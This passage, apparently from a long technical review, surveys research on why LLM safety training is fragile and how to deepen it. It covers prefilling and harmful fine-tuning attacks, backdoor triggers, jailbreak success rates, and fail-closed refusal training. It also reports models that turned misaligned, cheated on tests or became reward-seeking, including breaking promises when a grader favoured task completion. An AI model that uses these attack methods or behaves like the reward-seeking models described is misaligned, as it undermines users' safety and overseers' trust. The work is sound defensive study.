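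To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the narrowest gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state, since the later version had already passed through the earlier state and could be expected to fit the earlier outputs more easily.

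A second experiment tested for what they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

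Falling below models with less safety training is a striking result, similar to the poor performance of Guo and colleagues' 256-example copy. But unsafe examples would push a model towards unsafe answers even if pretraining did not. The mathematical argument also assumes that the model learned from all its data at once, although in practice the fine-tuning data come last.

In Waddington's picture, Ji and colleagues' claim is that pretraining carves the valley and safety training pushes the ball partway up its side, so any further training lets the ball roll back. The model would be canalized, but towards the behaviour developers wanted to change, which would be a reason to include safety material in pretraining.

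### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Besides weakening refusals, further training can introduce bad behaviour that nobody asked for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by giving malicious advice or stating that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI reports that training a model to cheat in realistic scenarios can have the same effect.

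One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and post-training selects a helpful assistant. Code that secretly harms its user is more typical of a malicious character, so the easiest way for the model to predict such code may be to shift towards that character, which it then also plays when answering other questions. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activation corresponding to such characters and linked them to the misbehaviour.

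Springer and colleagues offer their geometry as a complementary account. In their experiments, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the small Llama model's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.65, compared with 4.51 for openly harmful examples and 1.38 for mathematics. The weight changes also overlapped strongly with the sensitive directions. However, the score was based on answers to harmful requests, so it measured how far the model had stopped refusing them, rather than a tendency to produce harmful content unprompted. The overlap may help predict how much safe behaviour a dataset will remove, while the persona account offers a reason for the kind of behaviour that replaces it.

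The effect has limits. Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat and carried the habit over to quite different tasks, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

### Reinforcement learning as steady selection

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A long run repeats this many thousands of times. The process resembles breeding more than mutation, with the answers as the population and the score as fitness. Betley (2026) takes a similar view in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, arguing that the computations that influence a model's actions gain or lose influence through selection.

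Traits that the grader ignores can spread too. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which in its simplest form gives the change in the average value of a trait *z* as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where *w* is fitness and the bar marks an average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. In its toy simulation, a trait that never entered the reward rose when it was correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative.

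Suppose that 20% of a coding model's answers skip a permission check, and that these pass the tests 60% of the time, while the others pass 50%. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its pass rate, the share that skip the check rises to 23% after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty. This happens even though the training rewards only passing the tests and each round changes the share only slightly.

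The starting share matters as well, because selection cannot act on a trait that no answer displays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses population genetics to predict which behaviours a reinforcement learning run will spread. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of answers and scores Ā above the average, its gain per batch is

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 0.1% of answers gains 200 times less per batch than one in 20%. The report found that behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours still became much more or less common. Combining the starting share with the advantage gave better predictions. Geodesic, a research group, calls the resulting pattern "rich-get-richer" and studies how earlier training stages set the starting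 shares.

Reinforcement learning may favour reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes the grader rewards. This usually looks the same as doing what the developer wants, because graders mostly reward what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

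The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early version's rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. So the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests widened a similar gap from 33 to 86 points.

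This is a harder problem than lost refusals, because the good behaviour can survive while its cause changes. Similarly, the two crab rhythms were alike until a hormone affected them differently. More training may not help, since a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward, so there is nothing for training to correct.

It is unclear how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Differences in training may explain why. *Physics of RL* argues from a toy model that reward-seeking is more likely to become dominant when training is more varied. A trick that works in one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while guessing what the grader will reward is reinforced in every task. If training is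 varied enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very small starting share. Developers want varied training because it produces general skills, so they cannot simply avoid this pressure.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, and tests it on several models and training methods.

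### Random damage and directed change

Mutation is random with respect to fitness. A gene does not mutate more often because the change would be useful, and selection acts only afterwards. Gradient descent calculates which change to every weight would lower the loss and makes all of those changes at once. For a step of length η, the two typically alter the loss by

$$\text{random step: }\frac{\eta\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad \text{gradient step: }\eta\lVert g\rVert$$

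In a model with 8 billion weights, a gradient step is about 90,000 times as effective as a typical random step of the same size. A model's tolerance of random damage is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate further training. Springer and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

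Spare copies also protect less against directed change, such as further training, than against random damage. Suppose that refusal depends on the sum of ten identical weights, each equal to 1, and that any one of them would be enough. Random damage that disables each weight independently with probability 0.1 would almost never disable all ten. But if training favours less refusal and lowers each weight by 0.01 per step, all ten reach zero after 100 steps, just as a single weight would, because the gradient acts on every copy at the same time.

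Mutations occur in genes whether or not the cell is using them, so unused backup genes decay. Gradient descent, by contrast, does not change a weight if changing it would make no difference to the loss on the training examples. A refusal mechanism that has its own weights and that harmless examples never activate could therefore outlast one that they constantly affect. But most weights in current language models serve many purposes, so training on harmless material can change the ones that refusal depends on.

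## Spreading safety behaviour over the whole response

When Guo and colleagues made a damaged model begin each reply with an apology, most of its refusals came back, so the first few words of a reply seem to strongly affect the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. One remedy is to spread the safety behaviour over the whole response, so that a model that starts a harmful reply can still stop.

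### Measuring the depth of safety training

Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. Given the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tried the same openings on the pretrained model. Without a prescribed opening, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when its reply had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already made the model likely to continue a refusal once one was started, so safety training could succeed by changing only the opening.

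To find out whether it does, the researchers compared the aligned and pretrained models at each position in a response. Let *x* be the request and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before position *k*. The divergence at that position is

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and π is the probability each model gives it. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the aligned model gives them 99% and 1%, and the pretrained model 30% and 70%, the divergence is 1.14. If the models agree, it is 0.

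Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence at each token of harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer has begun, the assistant predicts the next word much as the pretrained model would. This makes it vulnerable to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the reply. The Llama 2 assistant gave no harmful answers without prefilling, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five prefilled harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time after forty.

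Shallowness may also explain part of the damage from fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained the assistant on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were by far the largest at the first few tokens, and six updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data also produced large early gradients. The assistant had learned to open its ordinary answers with a cheerful phrase, whereas the new examples began directly with the answer, and the researchers suspect that correcting this mismatch also disturbs the openings of refusals. Training on summaries brought the rate to 22.1% after 10 updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. This early rise fits poorly with Springer and colleagues' theory that the earliest updates are safe, although ten updates may be enough for the path to bend.

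### Training a model to recover

Imagine a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, and every later token a probability of 1 once the first is there. The whole answer has a probability of 0, yet anyone who supplies one token gets the rest. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that begin badly and recover. Each consists of a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. The result reads like two texts spliced together, which is why human writers would hardly ever produce it. The training minimizes

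$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term is small when the model refuses despite the bad start. The second term keeps the model's answers *y*′ to harmless requests *x*′ unchanged, and α, set to 0.2, controls the balance between the two. In half of the safety examples *k* was 0, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Llama 2's original safety training data are not public, so the researchers could not repeat that training and instead trained the finished assistant further on 256 harmful requests.

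The table shows how often hostile prompts succeeded.

| Class of attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized text in the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Requests disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The gain is largest for the attack that the training imitates, and it also depends on how many harmful tokens the training examples included. When training used at most five, attacks with five tokens succeeded 3.0% of the time, but attacks with forty succeeded 41.8% of the time. When training used up to 100, attacks with 160 succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

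Harm can also enter later in a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tested Llama 2 with attacks that place harmful text in the middle of a refusal. With 50 tokens of such text, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time after ordinary safety training and 22.3% after a form of recovery training. Training on harmful text at many positions reduced the rate to 3.4%. When the harmful text came at the start of the reply, the last two methods did about equally well, with success rates for the attack of 9.0% and 11.0%. Recovery training therefore protects only partly against harmful text at new positions.

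### Holding the first tokens in place

The second remedy accepts that safety depends on the opening and protects it during later fine-tuning. In place of the usual loss, Qi and colleagues minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly position *t* stays tied to the aligned model. The gradient is the one from ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied at each position by

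$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

At first the two models are identical and the multiplier is 1. Once fine-tuning makes a token ten times as likely as in the aligned model, the multiplier falls to 0.02 if β is 2, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening soon stops changing while the rest of the response trains almost normally.

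The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 after fine-tuning. The tests used plain harmful requests without a supplied opening. In the hidden-trigger row, the requests also included the trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning after recovery training | Early tokens held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
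| Harmful examples behind a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Recovery training made the model fairly resistant to harmless fine-tuning but left it exposed to hostile fine-tuning. Holding the early tokens helped against both, though on harmless data part of the improvement in the table came from a warm-up used in the same runs, which raises the size of the updates gradually over the first ten steps. On the summaries, ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up gave 3.8%, while the new objective without one gave 23.1%. The objective needs the warm-up because its multiplier starts at 1, which leaves the first large updates unrestrained. On the harmful examples, the warm-up alone did not help (89.4%), the objective alone gave 29.1%, and the two together gave 4.6%. A warm-up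 may therefore be enough for some harmless data, but hostile data need the constraint.

The constraint slightly reduces performance. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining every token as strongly as the early ones kept the model safe but reduced accuracy to 2.1%. The method also works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can require it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

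### Why training stops at the first few words

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, attribute shallowness to the way language models learn in general. The usual loss adds up one term for each token:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

They argue that early tokens receive a stronger gradient because they depend on shorter chains of computation and influence the prediction of every token after them. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning from human feedback would all share this weakness, because they all train a model that writes one token at a time.

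The evidence for this is thin. The paper defines the size of the gradient at each position, but it reports divergences and counts of "base-favored tokens", to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. For harmful requests, there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to competition during training and the later counts to too little training, so the theory could have explained almost any pattern. They also compared a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

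The argument also doesn't explain why recovery training works, since that training uses the same sum over tokens, yet its effect reaches far into the response. And in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores each one as a whole, so the training does not minimize this sum over a fixed set of responses.

Lyu and colleagues give a better explanation for supervised fine-tuning. If a model already gives the correct next token a probability *p*, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal unaided, so training on the later words changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if later tokens have probabilities near 1, training stays concentrated on the opening, both in supervised fine-tuning and in preference training with DPO.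 In real Llama models the average was closer to 0.5, so later tokens still received about half the maximum push.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate argument, which Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, supplies. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected from the whole response, given its first *t* tokens. Position *t* contributes to the gradient of expected harm by

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

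A token matters to the extent that choosing a different one would change the expected harm. Suppose that the first token settles whether the response is harmful, and that the model complies 10% of the time. The variance of expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the first token and 0 at every later one, so later tokens receive no safety signal. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon. Qi and colleagues add that, in practice, a model that nearly always refuses will rarely write the bad openings from which it could learn to recover.

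Young assumes the horizon is short but does not measure it in real models. All positions also share the same weights, so training on the opening can change later words without making them safer. A high divergence late in a response therefore does not prove deep safety. Qi and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which shows how far two models differ but not which is safer.

Young proposes penalizing a model for failing to turn back after a bad opening. In theory, this adds a constant to the log-odds of turning back. With a constant of 5, a 1% chance of turning back becomes 60%, but a 0.01% chance becomes only 1.5%. The penalty would have to be very large deep inside a harmful answer, where a pretrained model might almost never turn back.

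Shallowness thus has different causes under different objectives, and the data matter too. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), reports that the early tokens often contain what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that when a model is trained to assess a request before replying, the divergence peaks near the token that states the decision instead of at the start. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three post-training methods on three models and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal. None of the methods avoided reliance on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

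Bach and colleagues' own repair is further training that penalizes tokens the base model favours. It lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5. In Llama 2, the rate was almost the same after this repair (0.5%) as after recovery training (0.8%), so these results do not favour their theory over the others.

### Judging harm deep in a response

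Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to thousands of tokens. Models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100.

These models could still recognize harm. A chat model's input contains a short, fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. The marker normally appears once per reply, directly after the user's request, so the model has learned to begin its refusals there. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful response, many models stopped and refused.

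They built two defences on this. The first, "rethinking", pauses every 100 tokens, inserts the marker in a copy of the response and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the copy contains a refusal, the system stops the original. The second reads the model's activations at the inserted marker, without generating more text, and passes them to a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained on harmful and harmless conversations.

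The researchers compared the methods on Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) after 500 harmful tokens. Across four sets of requests, the unmodified model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and the version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. With rethinking, the model refused in 79% to 94% of cases, and the probe stopped the response in at least 99.7%. The probe's success rate stayed near 100% in every open model tested, even after 2,500 tokens. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in XSTest. That figure excludes the model's own refusals, and Gemma by itself refused 14.0% of these prompts.

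Fine-tuning widened the gap between the methods. After 50 updates on harmless Alpaca examples, refusals by the recovery-trained Gemma fell from 90% to 10% when the reply began with 100 harmful tokens. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 updates, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training protected Llama 2 when it was fine-tuned on harmless data, but they then tested it with plain requests, while Zhang and colleagues supplied a harmful opening. The apparent conflict may arise because harmless fine-tuning weakens the ability to recover more than it weakens ordinary refusal.

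If a probe can still detect harm thousands of tokens into a response, the weak point is probably the link between recognizing harm and choosing the next word. That agrees with Guo and colleagues' account of fine-tuning damage. The probe is limited evidence for this explanation, because any model that follows what a text is about must represent something a classifier could use to detect harm. Rethinking is stronger evidence, since the model writes the refusal itself. In a small DeepSeek model, the probe worked almost perfectly but rethinking did much worse, so a model can represent harm without having learned to act on it.

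The signal was also harder to read at the latest ordinary token of a response than at the inserted marker. Processing the marker seems to gather evidence that the model does not otherwise use. Ordinary safety training gives the model one chance per reply to refuse based on this evidence, and if an attacker gets past that point, the model rarely has another chance.

### Many positions, one mechanism

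A model that can refuse at any of several hundred positions probably has far fewer independent backups than that. If each position offered an independent 2% chance of turning back, only about 2% of harmful answers would last 200 tokens, because 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.02. Yet the original Llama 2 assistant, given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, went on to answer harmfully 57% of the time. Either the chance at each position is tiny or the positions tend to fail together. Both are likely, because each harmful token makes another more likely and the same weights produce them all.

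Spreading refusal over the response therefore helps against some disturbances more than others. Recovery training works like canalization when a reply opens badly, because replies that start differently end in the same refusal, as embryos with different Bicoid gradients end up with similar bands. If the weights change, the positions in the response are more like identical gene copies, which help less when a larger share of failures affects every copy at once. Harmful fine-tuning still raised the attack success rate of the recovery-trained Llama 2 to 55.2%. Spreading refusal over positions is different from redundant refusal, in which separate parts of the network can each produce a refusal.

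Moving the decision elsewhere does not remove the common weakness either. In *ShallowDefend*, overwriting the model's stated decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had also made the reply somewhat harder to change. Zhang and colleagues' probe is a partial exception, because its weights lie outside the model and fine-tuning the model does not change them. But the probe still depends on the model's activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the probe off.

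O'Regan (2025) reports in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that Prateek Mittal, a senior author of the paper with Qi, considers deeper alignment necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient on its own. His co-author Peter Henderson describes a balance between safety and usefulness, since tighter constraints on more tokens leave a model less flexible. In their experiments with Llama 2, the loss of usefulness was modest. When every safety example began with harmful text, prefilling attacks with 40 tokens succeeded 2.4% of the time, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 48.7.

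## Building several independent routes to refusal inside the network

Recovery training lets a model refuse at many points in a response, but probably by the same mechanism each time. Another approach builds several mechanisms into the network, so that one can still produce a refusal when another fails. Several groups have tried this since 2025 by switching off the model's main refusal mechanism during part of training, which forces the model to learn to refuse without it.

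### One direction and a few neurons

Research in 2024 found that refusal depended on a very small part of the network. Arditi and colleagues traced it in many models to one direction in the activations. Strengthening the activations along this direction made a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing the direction made refusals disappear. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, could restore 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Li and Kim, in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that safety in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model depended mainly on 1.4% of its units. Without those units, attacks on the model succeeded 86.5% of the time instead of 15.5%, though its average score on general tests fell only from 61.2% to 57.6%.

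Later studies found more than one refusal direction per model, but in the four models that Coalson and Hong (2026) tested in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the extra directions did not work as backups. Losing one direction raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 92%. All six kinds of jailbreak they tried (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) weakened activity along that same direction, by up to 83%.

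Extra refusal directions don't help if the model needs all of them to refuse, just as a duplicate gene adds no protection if the cell needs both copies. Coalson and Hong call existing models "fail-open", meaning that they stop refusing when part of the refusal mechanism breaks. They wanted refusal to be "fail-closed", so that the model would still refuse.

### Training without the earlier routes

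Their method repeats the same steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction that currently controls refusal in the model.
2. Add it to a list of all the directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing everything along the listed directions from its activations, at every layer and every token.
4. In the same round, train it to keep its original answers to 4,700 harmless requests, with nothing removed.

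The suppression is only a training exercise, and the finished model runs with all its directions available. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and token, the training step in round *k* replaces it with

$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the *k* listed directions. A small example shows why the method removes all the directions together. Let *h* be (3, 2, 1), and let the listed directions be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing both leaves (0, 0, 1), so the model has to refuse using the third number. Removing only the second direction leaves (0.96, −0.72, 1). The first number is smaller but not zero, so the model can still rely on the first direction.

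The loss has one term for each kind of request:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};Q_k)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{original}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal *y* to a harmful request *x* despite the suppression. The second is the divergence between the original model and the new one on harmless requests, weighted by λ. Without the second term, a model could keep the first small by refusing everything. When λ was raised from 0 to 2 in a small Gemma 2 model, the model answered 94.5% of harmless requests, up from 40.8%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1.

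### Five models and six attacks

They trained five models with 2 to 14 billion weights and compared the result with four other methods. Two were recovery training and DeepRefusal, which suppresses one refusal direction. The other two, CAT and latent adversarial training, are forms of adversarial training, which searches for small internal changes that would bring out a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse despite them. CAT changes the numbers that represent the prompt, while latent adversarial training makes its changes in later layers.

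The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered, so a higher share means less over-refusal.

| Training | Attack success, six jailbreaks | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% |
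| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% |

The safety gap between fail-closed and latent adversarial training is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), so the evidence that fail-closed training is safer than the best alternative is weak. The difference in over-refusal is much larger, but some of it may come from the training data, which included 200 other prompts from XSTest. Llama 2 also did worse than average, answering 72% of the XSTest prompts before the training and 46% after it. The five models still answered 97.5% of ordinary instructions.

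Recovery training did badly mainly because of one model, the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, where attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time. On the other four models, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for fail-closed training. FlipAttack, a jailbreak that scrambles the order of the words, succeeded against Gemma 82.0% of the time, the same rate as before recovery training. The attack reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%, and when Coalson and Hong restored that activity, it never succeeded. Adding the same amount of activity in a random direction left the success rate at 80.0%. Recovery training had evidently left this model with a single route to refusal. Fail-closed training cut FlipAttack's success rate to 21.5%, which was by far the worst result for fail-closed training in the comparison.

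Repeated attempts also help attackers. A program that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request eventually succeeded on 14% and 12% of requests to the fail-closed versions of Llama 2 and the small Gemma 2, respectively, compared with 98% and 82% for the original models.

### How independent the routes are

To check for real backups, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions from the trained Llama 3 one after another. Removing all ten raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a variant trained with only the newest direction suppressed in each round, the same procedure raised the rate steadily to 97%.

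Only the removal test distinguished the two versions. In an easier test, five of the ten directions in each version could make the model refuse many harmless requests when the researchers added them to its activations. The fact that several directions can each trigger a refusal is therefore no evidence that they can replace one another.

The 1% figure overstates the model's robustness, however, because the model was trained to refuse under almost exactly these conditions. Searching the finished model afresh for a refusal direction is a harder test. In Llama 3, one search method found a direction whose removal raised the attack success rate to 17.0%, more than removing all ten old directions did. Another method found none that mattered. In the other three models in this test, the rate never exceeded 1.5%.

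The training also did not produce ten working backups. In Llama 3, harmful requests activated the first five directions but hardly affected the last five. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in a way that a single direction cannot capture.

The first five directions also tend to weaken together. Jailbreaks reduced activity along them by 10% to 58%. Two of the attacks cut activity along the first two by more than half and along the next three by 25% to 45%, so some capacity to refuse remained each time. The method guarantees only geometric independence, meaning that no direction is a combination of the others, so whether they fail separately depends on the attack.

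The routes to refusal share a weakness to attacks that supply the start of the reply. Fail-closed training lowered the average success rate of such attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. But the trained Llama 3 still failed 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though it had the best score of all against jailbreaks. Its routes probably all act at the start of the reply. Spreading refusal over positions therefore protects against different failures than spreading it over directions, and a model may need both.

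Coalson and Hong did not test whether the routes survive later fine-tuning. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning on harmless data is the most common disturbance a released model faces. Spare routes may not help, since training can weaken all of them in the same step.

### Suppressing one direction at random places

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced, came earlier and differs in what it varies. It finds one refusal direction $\hat r$ before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes that direction at randomly chosen layers *l* and token positions *t*:

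$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h_{l,t}$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If *p* were 0.5, a given layer would lose the direction at a given token a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, as in recovery training.

The direction stays available at other layers and tokens, so a model can pass this exercise by rebuilding the same signal further on. This resembles canalization, in which a disturbed process returns to its usual path. Fail-closed training blocks the direction at every layer and token, so the model must learn another way to refuse.

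Xie, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families. In Coalson and Hong's tests, it also worked well against most jailbreaks, but it left Llama 3 more dependent on a single refusal direction than fail-closed training did. Removing a newly found direction gave an average attack success rate of 26.8% with DeepRefusal and 8.5% with fail-closed training. On Granite 4.1, a newer model, DeepRefusal had a lower jailbreak success rate (0.7% compared with 1.9%), but the model answered only 38% of the XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

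Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the direction during training, but found the new directions too unstable to use. Fail-closed training avoids this by searching once per round. DeepRefusal's evaluation also leaves out fine-tuning, which is outside its scope according to a footnote.

### Backups among neurons

Other groups have tried to build backups from neurons instead of directions. *SafeNeuron*, by Wang and colleagues (2026), finds the neurons most involved in safety and freezes them while preference training changes the rest of the network. The aim is for other neurons to learn the same function. One possible weakness is that the frozen neurons stay active. If they still produce a good refusal, training puts little pressure on the others to learn to do so.

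*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead switches the neurons off while the model is being fine-tuned for a customer's task. At each layer, a simple classifier learns to separate 750 harmful requests from 750 harmless ones by their activations. The method then suppresses the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. It runs the classifiers again every 200 training steps, because the neurons that matter change as the model learns.

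The safety part of the loss adds three terms:

$$L_{\text{safe}}=L_{\text{refuse}}+L_{\text{refuse, suppressed}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suppressed}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{normal}}\big)$$

The first rewards refusing harmful requests normally, the second rewards refusing them with the chosen neurons off, and the third keeps the two sets of outputs alike. The customer's task has its own loss, and its gradient often points against the safety gradient. When that happens, the method picks one of the two at random and removes the part that opposes the other. For gradients *a* and *b*, the corrected version of *a* is

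$$a'=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b$$

For example, if *a* is (1, −1) and *b* is (0, 2), then *a*′ is (1, 0). The step still makes progress on the first objective without undoing progress on the second.

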